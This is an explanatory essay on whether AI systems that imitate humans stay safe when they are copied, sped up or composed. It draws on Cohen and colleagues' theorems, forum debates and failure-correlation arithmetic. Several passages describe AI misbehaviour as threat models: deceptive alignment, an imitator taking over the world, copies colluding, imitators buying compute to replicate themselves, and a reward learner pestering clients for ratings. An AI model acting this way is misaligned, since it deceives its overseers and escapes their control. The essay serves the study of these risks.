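# Whether the safety of human imitators survives copying, speedup and composition

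## Human imitators and three ways of scaling them up

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an AI system learns to imitate someone from records of their behaviour. Some AI safety researchers think this method has a safety advantage, because a system that acts as a decent, ordinary person would should be about as safe as that person, and ordinary people rarely cause catastrophes. That argument covers one system doing one person's job, but few people want only that. The proposals that matter most would run thousands of copies of the system, run it many times faster than a person thinks, or make it part of a larger system whose parts consult one another. Whether the single system's safety carries over to these arrangements is an open question.

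### What an imitator learns to do

An imitator is an AI system trained to choose the actions a given human would choose in the same situation. The demonstrator is the human, or group of humans, whose behaviour the imitator learns. The imitator and the demonstrator each have a policy π, a rule that gives the probability π(a | h) of each action a after a history h of all actions and observations so far. The policy depends on the whole history because people do not react only to the latest message. For example, a person might answer the same email differently in the first week of a business relationship than after a quarrel.

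The rule uses probabilities because people are not consistent. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) gives the example of a travel agent who tells a colleague what kind of restaurant each fussy client needs tonight, such as one with plenty of vegetarian dishes or one with a Michelin star. She varies her requests from night to night and could not write down the odds she uses. If she asks for vegetarian dishes for a certain client on two nights out of three, an accurate imitator asks for them at the same rate.

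Reinforcement learning instead trains a system to take whatever actions raise a numerical score, called the reward. A reinforcement learner doing the travel agent's job, with clients' ratings as its reward, may find that pestering clients for five stars raises its ratings more than choosing good restaurants does. Training would then strengthen that behaviour. In an imitator, training would discourage it, because the agent would almost never pester anyone and a system that did so would predict her badly. Cohen and colleagues also distinguish pure imitation from methods that infer what the demonstrator wants and then pursue it, because a system that does this, like a reward maximizer, searches for effective means, including ones the demonstrator would never have thought of.

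If a human demonstrator would do something terrible once in a million working days, a perfect imitator would do it just as often. Any assurance about an imitator is therefore relative to the person it imitates. Here, a "guarantee" means a claim, proved or argued, that running the imitator is not much more dangerous than letting the demonstrator act. Cohen and colleagues prove such a guarantee for one imitator that can ask its demonstrator for help. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue informally that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction.

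### Why one imitator is not enough

A perfect imitator of a competent accountant does the work of one competent accountant. That may be worth money, but it barely affects the dangers that worry AI safety researchers. An imitator is only about as skilled as the person it imitates, so it cannot keep pace with systems rewarded in training for outperforming people. To get more out of an imitator, an operator has to run more copies, run them faster or organize them better.

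Michael Cohen's *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019), a short post on an AI safety forum, asked whether human imitators alone could prevent anyone from building a dangerous artificial general intelligence, either by establishing a single world authority or through worldwide coordination and policing. Cohen wrote that if they could, the approach seemed "pretty safe" to him. His reasons for optimism about the imitators' power were that they could run much faster than a human thinks and that operators could make very many of them.

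Cohen's recipe began with a group of people in a house with a computer. He wanted them to be happy and to try earnestly to follow instructions. Experimenters show them text, images, video and sound, and they respond at the keyboard. Whatever they type counts as an action, and whatever happens between two actions counts as an observation. A learning algorithm then searches for the policy that best explains the household's record, taking into account how plausible each candidate was at the start. Once the operators are satisfied, they freeze that policy and run it. For the sake of argument, Cohen assumed unlimited computing power. He relied on a theoretical result that if the true policy is among the candidates, then with enough data the chosen policy's predictions come as close to the truth as one likes. In the comments on the post, he extended the scheme to many households, numbering each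 one's records so that operators could choose which household a given imitator should resemble.

Readers pressed him on how many imitators the plan would need. He was sure seven billion would be enough, since that would provide one watcher for each person on Earth, and he thought one watcher could probably handle ten people. After further discussion, he found a thousand plausible but was not ready to defend that number. He also wondered whether ten might be enough if they could earn money and buy computing power to run more copies of themselves. The jobs he had in mind included monitoring computers and individuals, writing code, hacking, phishing and managing other imitators.

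At the upper end of that range, the argument for safety shifts from the imitators' character to the operators' control. For a single imitator, Cohen relied on the character of the people it copies. When Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI safety, asked in the *Just Imitate Humans?* thread what would keep billions of them in check, Cohen answered mostly in terms of control. The operators decide what each imitator observes, so they can easily reward and punish imitators, watch everything, and keep everyone content with some computing time. He compared the task to holding together a power structure over a vast number of humans, which he thought history had shown to be solvable. Wei Dai doubted that history contained a robust solution, and added that holding so much power might corrupt the real humans in charge.

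More recent proposals have a narrower aim, usually research. *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, another forum post, argues that a faithful simulation of a human can run faster as hardware improves, so its owners would not immediately fall behind the makers of ever larger language models. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, imagines people running digital versions of themselves to do safety research a hundred times faster. He expects pure imitation to get less from each unit of computing power than the usual method of training a huge model and then applying reinforcement learning, and he guesses that the gap is worse than a constant factor. If he is right, developers who use imitators will be tempted to push copying and speedup to extremes, because an imitator run modestly would lose to its competitors.

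### Copying, speedup and composition

Copying means running many instances of the same trained imitator at once, each of which is called a copy. An insurance company might train an imitator on its best claims adjuster, start a thousand copies and give each a different file. No copy needs information about the others.

Speedup means running an imitator to do more thinking per calendar hour than a person does. A single imitator of a contract lawyer, running at a hundred times human speed, could do a hundred working days of reading and drafting for a negotiation in one day, while the people on the other side still worked at human speed.

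Composition joins imitators into one system in which some use the outputs of others. For example, an imitator of an editor could answer a question about a long manuscript by sending one chapter to each of ten other imitators and writing its answer from their replies, without reading the manuscript itself. The best-known design is HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), an idealized tree in which a human answers a question with help from copies of that human, who can consult further copies. HCH is the ideal behind amplification, which makes a more capable system by letting a human or model delegate parts of a task to copies of a model.

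Real proposals combine all three methods. Cohen's imitators, for example, were numerous and fast, and some managed others. The methods are still worth considering separately because each makes a safety guarantee harder to maintain for a different reason. Copying gives the harmful act more chances to occur. Speedup removes the time in which slower humans might notice and intervene. Composition puts imitators in situations where most of what they see was written by other imitators.

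An example with invented numbers, chosen for easy arithmetic, will make the strains comparable. Nobody has measured anything like them. Suppose an imitator has a one-in-a-million chance of committing a seriously harmful act on each working day. That would be respectable for a human employee, who would have about a one-in-a-hundred chance of committing at least one such act over a forty-year career of about 10,000 working days. Now suppose an operator deploys the imitator in one of two ways.

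| Deployment | What runs | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| A workforce | 1,000 copies, each at 100 times human speed | 100,000 human working days for every working day on the calendar |
| A tree | Each node asks ten others, to a depth of three | 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 nodes behind one answer |

A node is one human or imitator in a tree, who sees only its own question and the answers it receives. The workforce does ten human careers' worth of work a day. At that volume, a failure rate that seems negligible for one employee is not obviously negligible, and a safety claim stated per imitator or per day needs restating before it applies. The volume alone does not show that the workforce is dangerous, since it also includes ten careers' worth of honest work.

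A system of imitators' comparison system is the arrangement of real humans against which its safety is measured. For one imitator, the fair comparison is the same person in the same situation. For a workforce of imitators, it could be 1,000 different people, 1,000 identical twins, or one person with a very long life. A claim that scaled imitators are "as safe as humans" means little unless the comparison system is specified.

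### An accurate imitator in a situation no human has been in

Many critics of imitation learning doubt that training would produce an accurate imitator at all. In the *Just Imitate Humans?* thread, one commenter pictured training as a gradual change from a jumble of rules of thumb to something like an agent with goals. The first such agent would be only roughly human. Further training could then improve its predictions by making it more rational instead of giving it more human values, which would result in a clever system with somewhat alien aims. Cohen agreed that current methods, scaled up, could produce such a system, though he was fairly hopeful that a bias towards fast or memory-light programs would exclude it. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* raised the concern that a learner might pick up superhuman planning, because that is probably simpler to describe than human planning.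 Cohen replied that a hypothesis of such powerful planning predicts dangerous behaviour that the humans never show, so a Bayesian learner, which weighs explicit hypotheses against the evidence, discards it. The critic called this a very good argument, but he was picturing something closer to a neural network, which might pass through a dangerous stage of planning before it learned to plan with human limits. Wei Dai also worried that an imitation accurate enough to be safe is a much smaller target than general intelligence, so someone may build general intelligence first.

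Even an imitator that reproduces the demonstrator's probabilities exactly, after every possible history, may not be safe when its history is one that no human has ever had. Another commenter in the thread pointed out that an imitator would have to make plans in a world where it can copy itself, where it thinks faster as it acquires computing power and where nobody can give it a hug. None of this appears in recordings of people at a keyboard. A sceptic called shminux said that people are reasonably benign while they have little power over others, and expected a group of imitators with a great deal of power to turn into a clique hostile to real humans. This objection is about people, so better learning would only make the imitator more faithful to what they do when they have such power.

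Cohen had an answer here too. He suggested predicting what an imitator will do in a strange situation by asking what the real humans do when someone calls them in to handle it. Do they start to wonder whether they are real, or try to take over the world? If the people were well-adjusted, he did not expect everyone to end up dead, however odd things became. The test is sensible wherever the situation can be staged, for example by showing a household a message claiming that it is a simulation and observing the reaction. But nobody can give a household the experience of being one of a thousand identical households, or of waiting the equivalent of a hundred days for a reply that arrives the next morning.

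Wyeth's version of the proposal starts from a limiting case, a digital emulation made by scanning a person's brain, whose initial accuracy is not in dispute. Although he strongly supports the proposal, he treats the conditions under which the emulation runs as a separate source of danger. He is confident that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original, but he allows that running it 10,000 times faster than everything around it until it goes insane could break this bond. He thinks competent schemes would avoid that. He also suspects that an emulation would drift away from its original over time without deliberate countermeasures.

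In the invented example, the one-in-a-million rate describes ordinary working days. Multiplying it by 100,000 gives a forecast only if a day is also ordinary in an office that is sped up and a thousand times larger. Establishing this is the harder half of the problem for anyone judging a proposal to scale imitators, and better training cannot do it.

### Present models are not pure imitators

Experiments on the language models that companies already run in huge numbers can't easily settle these questions. These models begin as imitators of a sort, because in pretraining they learn to predict the next piece of text in a large collection, much of it by human writers. But the collection includes the words of saints, fraudsters and fictional aliens, so there is no single demonstrator whose safety could serve as a benchmark. Developers then train the models further. *RL, but don't do anything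 I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all current cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learners kept close to a purely predictive base model by a penalty for straying from it.

The developers' own documents fit that description. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, the launch page for the model released in September 2026, jointly credits pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5 System Card* (July 2026) reports that training after pretraining aimed at an assistant whose behaviour matches the values in a document the company calls Claude's constitution, which is a different aim from copying any person. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model lists, among other data, prompts and preference data for reinforcement learning.

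People disagree about how much the added training matters. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, estimates that reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks might supply only 0.01% of the information a model absorbs, even if it took half of the computing power spent on training. The reasoning that models write out before answering is still mostly readable, which he takes as further evidence that imitation dominates. A commenter objected that the share of information is the wrong measure, because some information, such as which pastry a certain bakery is famous for, has no bearing on safety, and changing a model's goals might take very little information but matter greatly for safety. Byrnes agreed with much of this but maintained that pretraining shapes goals too.

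The objection is strong where safety is concerned, and it limits how far tests of present models can show whether human imitators are safe or unsafe. If a thousand copies of a commercial model collude, reinforcement learning may be the cause, and a faithful imitator of a conscientious clerk might have behaved better. Copies that work together without trouble may do so because they were trained to be agreeable assistants, and a pure imitator would not have had that training.

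## What is guaranteed for one imitator

The claim that an imitator is about as safe as its demonstrator comes in two forms. One is an informal argument from human history, which covers only human extinction. The other is a set of theorems about one learning algorithm. The theorems apply to any event one chooses to call bad, but they rest on assumptions that are hard to meet. The two forms fail at different points as an operator scales up the imitator, so judging a safety claim requires knowing which form it relies on.

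### The argument from the human record

Cohen and Hutter observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would then accept human extinction. An AI system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be easy to tell apart from a human, but training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from its demonstrator. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who predicts a catastrophe from imitation learning should carefully justify every step of the argument.

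They then respond to six arguments for expecting such a catastrophe, most of which suppose that a subroutine inside the imitator hijacks it. They trace one to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI. In that argument, predicting a person well sometimes requires deciding what to pay attention to. The part of the program that makes those decisions has the goal of predicting accurately, and most goals are easier to reach with the whole world's resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that a goal-directed part must choose using some model of what its choices bring about. So far, its choices have only affected a computation that ends when the prediction comes out. A model confined to that computation fits everything the part has experienced and is much simpler than one in which its choices reach through the computer into the outside world, so the part would have no reason to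 think it could take over anything.

Another of the six is deceptive alignment, in which a subroutine with its own goals imitates faithfully during training to avoid being changed, then pursues those goals once the system is in use. Cohen and Hutter object that this subroutine would need beliefs about a world that continues after the network's next update, and that its experience gives it no grounds for them. They also argue that the subroutine could not protect itself, because its only useful job during training would be to approve the output of the part that imitates. A constant "yes" would do that job equally well, so further training should gradually remove the subroutine. They do not consider this argument conclusive, since it depends on how the network is built and gets more complicated if the same parameters serve both parts.

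These replies, if they hold, make it more likely that training produces a faithful imitator, but they do not settle what it would do with more power than any human has had. The preprint discusses neither copies nor speed, and neither appears in the abstract of the version that Cohen and Hutter published in *AI Magazine* in November 2025.

### Inability and unwillingness

Vasco Grilo posted Cohen and Hutter's preprint to the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2024. In the comments, Matthew Barnett agreed with their conclusion but found the argument weak. He wrote that no human has ever controlled humanity, because no human has ever been able to, so there is "zero data" on what a person would do with the opportunity. He thought some people would certainly take it. Barnett himself thought imitation learning was safe because he doubted it would give AI systems godlike powers. He considered that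 a poor foundation in the long run, because keeping a system weak can make almost any AI proposal safe.

Grilo answered mostly with claims about what people want. He argued that extra resources are worth less to someone who already has plenty, so a random person given $10 million would not take large risks to turn it into $10 trillion. People also usually gain power gradually, so a good imitator would treat a sudden leap as out of character. People seek power largely to win praise from others, and extinction would leave nobody to praise them. He added that there would probably be many imitators and that innovations have historically spread through the economy, so a single imitator was unlikely to get far ahead of all the others.

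Barnett accepted that an imitator would probably share the human distaste for very large gambles. But he did not see gradualism as a sign of restraint, because he thought people gain power slowly only for lack of a faster way. He would be surprised if fewer than one person in ten wanted $10 trillion without the broad consent of others, assuming they could get and spend it. Both sides were "pretty confident" that most people would not want extinction, but Barnett insisted that this was an extrapolation to conditions nobody has experienced and lacked thousands of years of evidence.

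Barnett is right that if nobody could have done a thing, we can infer very little about motives from the fact that nobody did it. The rest of the argument is a judgement about human character, which is stronger for extinction than for tyranny. It is also a judgement about people in general, whereas an imitator has a particular demonstrator. If one person in ten would seize a fortune without consent, a demonstrator chosen at random would have a one-in-ten chance of being such a person, in which case every copy of the imitator would share the trait.

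Gwern Branwen imagined a text imitator that comes to believe it is writing the origin story of a superintelligence, and continues the story by taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author does not know how to take over the world. A faithful imitation of that author would describe the villain's strategy in broad strokes, which would not work as a plan even if the imitator's output were connected to the internet. This is a good answer for an imitator with one author's knowledge, but it relies on the author's ignorance for safety.

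That ignorance may not last. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that developers train on almost all written text, along with images and video, which gives their systems broader knowledge than any one human has. These systems can also use external tools, write new ones, and run search algorithms at a volume that people cannot match. The paper adds that self-replication alone might take an imitation-trained system past human abilities. The point about broad knowledge does not apply to an imitator of one named person, but the others do. Copying and speedup increase what an imitator can do without changing its motives. Each copy therefore weakens a safety case that rests on the demonstrator's limited abilities, though a case that rests on the demonstrator's good character may survive if that character holds up in strange conditions.

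### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

The formal guarantee, which Cohen and colleagues published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2022, concerns a harder problem than predicting a person's next action. An imitator's actions affect what it sees next, so one early mistake can lead to situations that the demonstrator would never have reached and that the records don't cover. According to Cohen and colleagues, earlier theory dealt with this only in settings that restart, as when a learner driver gets a new car after every crash, whereas a sales representative's relationship with a client does not restart. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that mistakes can accumulate quickly even with restarts. If a simple imitator errs at a rate ε in the situations that the demonstrator meets, its errors in the situations it creates for itself can grow to T²ε, where T is the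 number of actions before the restart.

Cohen and colleagues handle this with an imitator that never stops learning and hands some decisions back to the demonstrator.

1. It holds a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, each of which is a policy π with a starting weight w(π). The weights are all positive and add up to 1. The list can be infinite, as long as one can number its members. It could contain every program below a certain running time, for example, with more weight on the shorter ones.
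2. Whenever the demonstrator chooses an action, it multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability which that candidate gave to the action, and rescales the weights so that they again add up to 1. The result is the posterior, the weight each candidate deserves after the evidence so far. Actions that the imitator chose for itself do not count, since they carry no evidence about the human.
3. It ranks the candidates by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. These candidates form the top set. The operator chooses the number α, between 0 and 1, and a smaller α keeps more candidates.
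4. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any candidate in the top set gives to that action, and takes the action with that probability.
5. Those lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, θ, it queries the demonstrator, who then chooses the action.

Suppose the demonstrator is an insurance adjuster and two candidate models remain in the top set. For the current claim, one gives a 70% chance of approval and a 30% chance of refusal, and the other gives 60% and 40%. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any candidate in the set assigns to it, so it approves with probability 0.6 and refuses with probability 0.3. It asks the adjuster with the remaining probability of 0.1. If the candidates assigned the same probabilities, it would never ask. If either candidate assigned zero probability to forging a document,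 the imitator would never forge one on its own, whatever probability the other assigned.

The travel agent described earlier comes from the test case for this algorithm. She has three clients and chooses four features for each restaurant. For each client, each feature has one of three possible probabilities, so there are about half a million candidate models of her. A client quits once the record of recommendations makes some other set of tastes more than 100 times as likely as the client's own. After 1,000 steps in one run, the best-supported model gave a probability of about 0.22 to recommending the second client a restaurant with a Michelin star and a photogenic room, but without many vegetarian dishes or unfamiliar local specialities. Other models in the top set gave probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44, so the imitator used the lowest, 0.11. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it queried the agent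 about 487 times on average, and no client ever quit. A client needs a restaurant in three steps out of eight, so the agent made about 4% of the decisions herself.

Half a million models of four yes-or-no choices are far simpler than a model of a person would be. Current language models do not work this way, because the method used to build them includes neither a top set nor a query to a human.

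### The theorems

Write w for the starting weight of the true model of the demonstrator and |A| for the number of available actions. One quantity appears in nearly all the results:

s = |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

Theorem 1 limits the querying. If one cubes the query probability θ at every step and adds up the cubes for ever, the expected total is at most s:

E[ Σ θ³ ] ≤ s

The imitator may keep asking forever, but it must ask less and less often, or the sum would be infinite. Without this result the others would be trivial, because an imitator that always asked would match its demonstrator perfectly but save no work.

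Theorem 2 concerns the top set. The probability that the true model is in the top set at every step, for ever, is at least

1 − α/w

An operator therefore wants α to be far smaller than w. The remaining results apply when this favourable event, called E, occurs.

Theorem 4 compares whole courses of events. It uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, which is zero when the two are identical. Take the distribution over everything that happens in the first t steps when the imitator runs, and the same distribution when the demonstrator makes every choice. Given E, the divergence of the first from the second is at most

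s^(1/3) × t^(2/3) / (1 − α/w)² − log(1 − α/w)

This limit grows more slowly than t, so the divergence per step shrinks towards zero. The direction of the comparison rules out events that only the imitator would cause, but allows for events that only the demonstrator would cause.

Theorem 5 is the safety result. Let B be any bad event in the first t steps, let P(B) be its probability if the demonstrator had acted throughout, and let Q(B and E) be the probability that the imitator brings it about while the true model stays in the top set. Then

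Q(B and E) ≤ t²s / [ log( t²s / 27P(B) ) − 3 log log( 1 + t^(2/3) s^(1/3) / 3P(B)^(1/3) ) ]³

The right-hand side approaches zero as P(B) does, though very slowly. Cohen and colleagues call this preserving unlikeliness. Unlike earlier theory, it does not require a limit on how bad an event could be. They think this suits the real world, where people tolerate one-in-ten mishaps but keep the chance of devastating events below 1%. A rise from one in a billion to 1% should therefore worry us much more than a rise from 1% to 2%.

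The adjuster example shows why the result holds. If the first candidate, with its 30% chance of refusal, is the true one, the imitator refuses on its own with probability 0.3. It also passes one decision in ten to the adjuster, who refuses 30% of those, which brings the total to 0.33. That is 1.1 times the human's probability, or 1 + θ times. In general, while the true model is in the top set, the imitator's own probability for an action cannot exceed the human's, because it uses the lowest estimate available. Querying can add at most θ times the human's probability. Over many steps these factors multiply, and each approaches 1 as queries become rare.

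The proof does not show that every bad event is at most slightly more likely with the imitator than with the human. Theorem 1 limits querying only on average, and a rare bad event might occur in the unusual runs where the imitator stays uncertain for a long time and the factors accumulate. The rarer the event, the more unusual those runs can be, which is why the bound in Theorem 5 falls so slowly.

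### What the bound is worth over a long run

Cohen and colleagues do not put numbers into Theorem 5, so the figures that follow are plain arithmetic on their formulas and not findings of the paper. The last steps of their proof can be rearranged into a more convenient form. To show that Q(B and E) is at most some chosen value p, it is enough that

log(1/P(B)) ≥ log(1/p) + t^(2/3) × (s/p)^(1/3)

The left-hand side measures how unlikely the event is for the human, on a logarithmic scale. The number of steps appears on the right as t^(2/3). To get the same assurance for a run N times as long, the operator needs the human's log-improbability to be roughly N^(2/3) times as large, or about 100 times as large for a run 1,000 times as long.

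The starting level, s, is very large even in a very easy case. With two possible actions, a true model that begins with a tenth of all the weight, and α = 0.001, s is about 504 billion.

| Limit wanted on the imitator's chance | log(1/P(B)) needed for 1 step | For 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Anything below certainty | about 8,000 | about 800,000 |
| 1% | about 37,000 | about 3.7 million |
| One in a million | about 800,000 | about 80 million |

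Theorem 5 gives no information about even a single step unless the human's probability of the event is below e^(−8,000), a decimal with more than 3,400 zeros before its first nonzero digit. This means the event's log-improbability must exceed 8,000, while that of a one-in-a-million event is about 14.

For short runs, an intermediate result in the proof gives a much tighter bound than Theorem 5. Since θ cannot exceed 1, each step, meaning a single action such as sending an email, can at most double the human's probability. A one-in-a-million event is then at most a two-in-a-million event after one step and about a one-in-a-thousand event after ten. After 20 steps, which may take less than a morning, the bound exceeds 1 and no longer rules anything out. With the same numbers, Theorem 5 improves on this doubling rule only after about 1.5 trillion steps, and until then the log-improbability needed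 grows in proportion to the length of the run. The one-in-a-million daily rate in the running example could not come from these theorems, so an operator who quoted it would need to have measured it or argued for it in some other way.

The doubling rule is more useful against feats that the human could manage only by luck. Suppose that typing a certain 100-letter passage would do great damage, and that the demonstrator does not know the passage and might as well pick each letter at random. Her chance of typing it is 1 in 26^100. Doubling her chance at each letter gives the imitator a chance of at most 1 in 13^100, which is still negligible. Real disasters can be caused in many ways and people do not type at random, so the example makes the guarantee look stronger than it is in practice. Still, the guarantee protects well against what the demonstrator is unable to do and only weakly against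 what she is able but unlikely to do, so Barnett's distinction applies to the mathematics too.

Events with zero probability under the demonstrator also have zero probability under the imitator, however long it runs, because doubling zero any number of times still gives zero. This guarantee can fail only if the true model drops out of the top set, and the probability of that happening at any point in the run is at most α/w, here 1%.

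The same 1% applies to every other bad event, so no overall assurance for these settings can be better than 1%. To reduce the gap to one in a million, the operator would have to lower α from 0.001 to 0.0000001. The imitator would then keep far more candidates in its top set and could query for much longer, and the thresholds in the first row of the table would rise by a factor of 10,000.

A weak upper limit does not show that the imitator is dangerous, and the travel agent's imitator behaved far better than the theory guarantees. With α set at 10⁻¹⁴, as in that experiment, and equal starting weights for all the models, Theorem 1 limits the sum of the cubed query probabilities only to about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The imitator needed a few hundred queries. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α unfortunate and their route to the proof circuitous, and they do not know whether a better bound exists.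 Until someone finds one, the theorems support the claim that cautious imitation can work in principle, but they do not provide a failure rate that anyone could multiply by a number of copies or days.

### Two assumptions behind the theorems

All the theorems assume realizability, meaning that the demonstrator's true policy is on the list of candidates. In the travel agency, the list included it by construction. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is often infeasible for a real person, because a computational model of someone will always differ somewhat from that person. They think it plausible that the imitator would still avoid a bad event if the closest model on the list rarely produced it, but they have not proved this.

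A list may contain the true model but give it very little weight. The example above gave it a weight of 0.1. If weights halve with each extra bit of program length, as in one of the paper's suggestions, a model of a person only 1,000 bits long would start with a weight of around 10⁻³⁰⁰. Because α has to be smaller still, the bounds get worse with roughly the fourth power of 1/w. The operator also has to estimate w to choose α, and the paper has no general advice on estimating it.

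One partial remedy is to let the demonstrator make all the choices for an initial period, and to use the weights at the end of that period as the starting weights. If half the candidate models confidently predict one action and half another, a single observation nearly doubles the weight of the true model, and a run of such observations raises it exponentially. If instead each rival differs from the true model at only one step, the first at step one, the second at step two and so on, each observation removes only one rival and the true model's weight barely changes. The second kind of rival is the worrying one for safety, because a model that matches a person on every ordinary day but departs from them once, in an emergency, would be very hard to rule out beforehand.

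Theorems 4 and 5 also assume fairness. An environment is fair if its response to an action does not depend on whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it, and a demonstrator is fair if her behaviour does not depend on which earlier choices were hers. The assumption is reasonable, since no imitator could make events unfold as they would have for a human if the world treats the two differently, but it can easily fail. A client who discovers that software wrote half the messages might become suspicious or try to trick the software. A demonstrator who answers one query in a hundred may approve things she would have questioned had she handled the whole case. Timing can also break fairness if other people notice that some replies take a second and others come only after someone wakes up.

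### How exact the imitation has to be

Nobody will build a perfect imitator of a person, so it matters a lot how quickly safety declines as the imitation gets less accurate. In a critique of a plan by Paul Christiano, the researcher who proposed amplification, Yudkowsky accepted that an exact imitation of a human would be exactly as trustworthy as that human. He considered this a real advantage over training a system to win a human's approval. But he did not find it obvious how quickly this guarantee weakens when the imitation is inexact, and he thought the answer depended on the kind of inexactness.

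Yudkowsky thought most of the assurance would survive if the imitator was known to differ from Christiano only in having an IQ five points lower. A slightly duller Christiano would not hide malicious code in a program for solving Rubik's cubes. If the imitator's outputs were only numerically close to the human's, he expected the assurance to disappear quickly under clever, deliberately chosen deviations. If the only evidence of accuracy was that people could not tell the imitator from a human, he thought there was no assurance against harms that people cannot detect.

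In the running example, suppose the demonstrator would do something seriously harmful on one working day in a million. If the imitator's probabilities are never more than 10% above hers in relative terms, its rate is at most 1.1 in a million. If its probabilities are within 0.001 of hers in absolute terms, its rate could be about one in a thousand, a thousand times hers. This second imitator would still predict her ordinary behaviour almost perfectly, so the fault would hardly affect its score on a test of average accuracy. Cohen and colleagues' algorithm is designed for relative closeness, which is the right kind for safety, but the limits they can prove soon become too loose to use.

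Yudkowsky argued that copying someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. Building a Go program that beats the nineteenth-century master Shusaku is easier than building one whose play a scholar cannot distinguish from his. A person is far cleverer than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. By this reasoning, a system able to imitate a human exactly would have to be extremely capable, which supports Wei Dai's worry that someone may build general intelligence first. Developers who settled for an easier, less accurate imitation would then have to show that its errors were harmless.

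Christiano agreed that exact imitation would solve the problem but that nobody should count on achieving it. His plan relied on other safeguards, including a more capable overseer that could inspect a system's reasoning for hidden side effects, and methods for finding the situations where a system was most likely to behave badly. He said he would largely accept that the plan was doomed if someone convinced him that either safeguard was impossible.

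## Counting the copies and asking whether they fail together

Suppose the insurance company runs 1,000 copies of its best claims adjuster, each working separately on its own files at normal human speed. Each copy has the running example's one-in-a-million daily chance of a seriously harmful act. Whether this workforce is as safe as the adjuster depends on which humans we compare it with and whether the copies fail independently or together.

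### Choosing the comparison system

A guarantee for one imitator does not make 1,000 copies as safe as one adjuster. For that, the whole workforce would need a one-in-a-million chance of harm per day while doing a thousand times her work. One adjuster with a thousand-year career is also a poor comparison, because she would do one thing at a time and remember her mistakes, and her employer would have centuries to notice a bad habit. The copies do all of that work in a year, and none of them learns from the others' mistakes.

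People who expect an AI workforce to resemble a large company are comparing it with 1,000 different adjusters. Long experience with such groups shows that a few employees steal, most do not, and colleagues sometimes notice. The human record that Cohen and Hutter rely on also comes from different people living together. But much of the safety of such a group comes from its variety. If one person in ten would seize a fortune without consent, as Barnett suspected, 1,000 strangers would still include about 900 who would not. With 1,000 copies of one random stranger, there would be a one-in-ten chance that every copy would seize it.

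Under a guarantee for one imitator, the imitator will act roughly as the demonstrator would after any given history. Applied to 1,000 copies, the guarantee supports only a comparison with 1,000 duplicates of her. These would be adjusters who share her temper, her weak spots and every memory up to the day the recordings stopped, and who then work separately. No such group has ever existed, and even identical twins have different memories. So even if the imitation is flawless, the guarantee only shows that the workforce is about as safe as this hypothetical group.

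### One failure or a thousand

Over a year of 250 working days, a single copy has about a 0.025% chance of committing at least one seriously harmful act. If the copies fail independently, one copy's failure tells us nothing about the others. The workforce then has 250,000 separate chances to do harm, and the probability that at least one copy does so is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^250,000 ≈ 22%

If the copies always fail together, the probability that any of them does harm falls back to about 0.025%, the same as for a single copy. But when a failure does happen, all 1,000 copies do harm.

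The expected number of harmful acts is 0.25 per year whether the copies fail independently or together. Correlation changes only how the acts cluster. Independent copies would cause one incident about every four years, which would give the company a warning and a chance to change something. Fully correlated copies would cause no incidents for about 4,000 years on average, and then 1,000 in one day.

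Whether correlation is good or bad therefore depends on the harm. If one copy could cause a catastrophe alone, the company should prefer correlated copies, because correlation makes a year with any failure almost 900 times less likely. The company should prefer independent copies if the harm takes 100 copies acting on the same day, such as draining its reserves through many payments that are each too small to attract attention. The chance of this happening in a year is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁸ if the copies are independent, but it is as high as the chance of a single failure if they are fully correlated.

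Real copies would probably fall somewhere in between. Safety engineers have long handled this with the beta-factor model, in which some of a component's failures come from a cause that strikes every component at once, and the rest strike separately. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* (2026) applies the model to AI systems that check one another, and *More Agents, More Reliable* (2026) uses a similar one for three AI agents whose answers go to a vote. For the 1,000 adjusters, it gives these results:

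| Share of each copy's risk that comes from a common cause | At least one copy does harm during the year | At least 100 copies do harm on the same day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | about 10⁻⁴⁵⁸ |
| 1% | 22% | 1 in 400,000 |
| 50% | 12% | 1 in 8,000 |
| All | 0.025% | 1 in 4,000 |

If a common cause accounts for only 1% of the risk, it hardly changes the chance of a single incident, but it creates nearly all of the chance of a mass failure. Anyone who relies on independence to prevent coordinated harm therefore has to show that the common share is very close to zero. Direct testing cannot show this, because even with a 1% share, any two given copies would both fail on the same day only about once in 100 million working days.

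### Where the adjuster's one in a million comes from

The daily rate does not measure how much of the risk the copies share, because very different facts about the adjuster could produce the same rate. She may be dangerous only on days when several pieces of bad luck coincide. Copies with different files would have such days at different times, so their failures would be mostly independent.

She might instead be dangerous only after one rare kind of message, such as a convincing threat against her family. Every copy that received this message would then be likely to do the same thing, and an outsider who discovered it could send it to all of them. Or the one in a million might be the company's estimate of the chance that she, and therefore every copy of her, has been waiting for years to ruin her employer.

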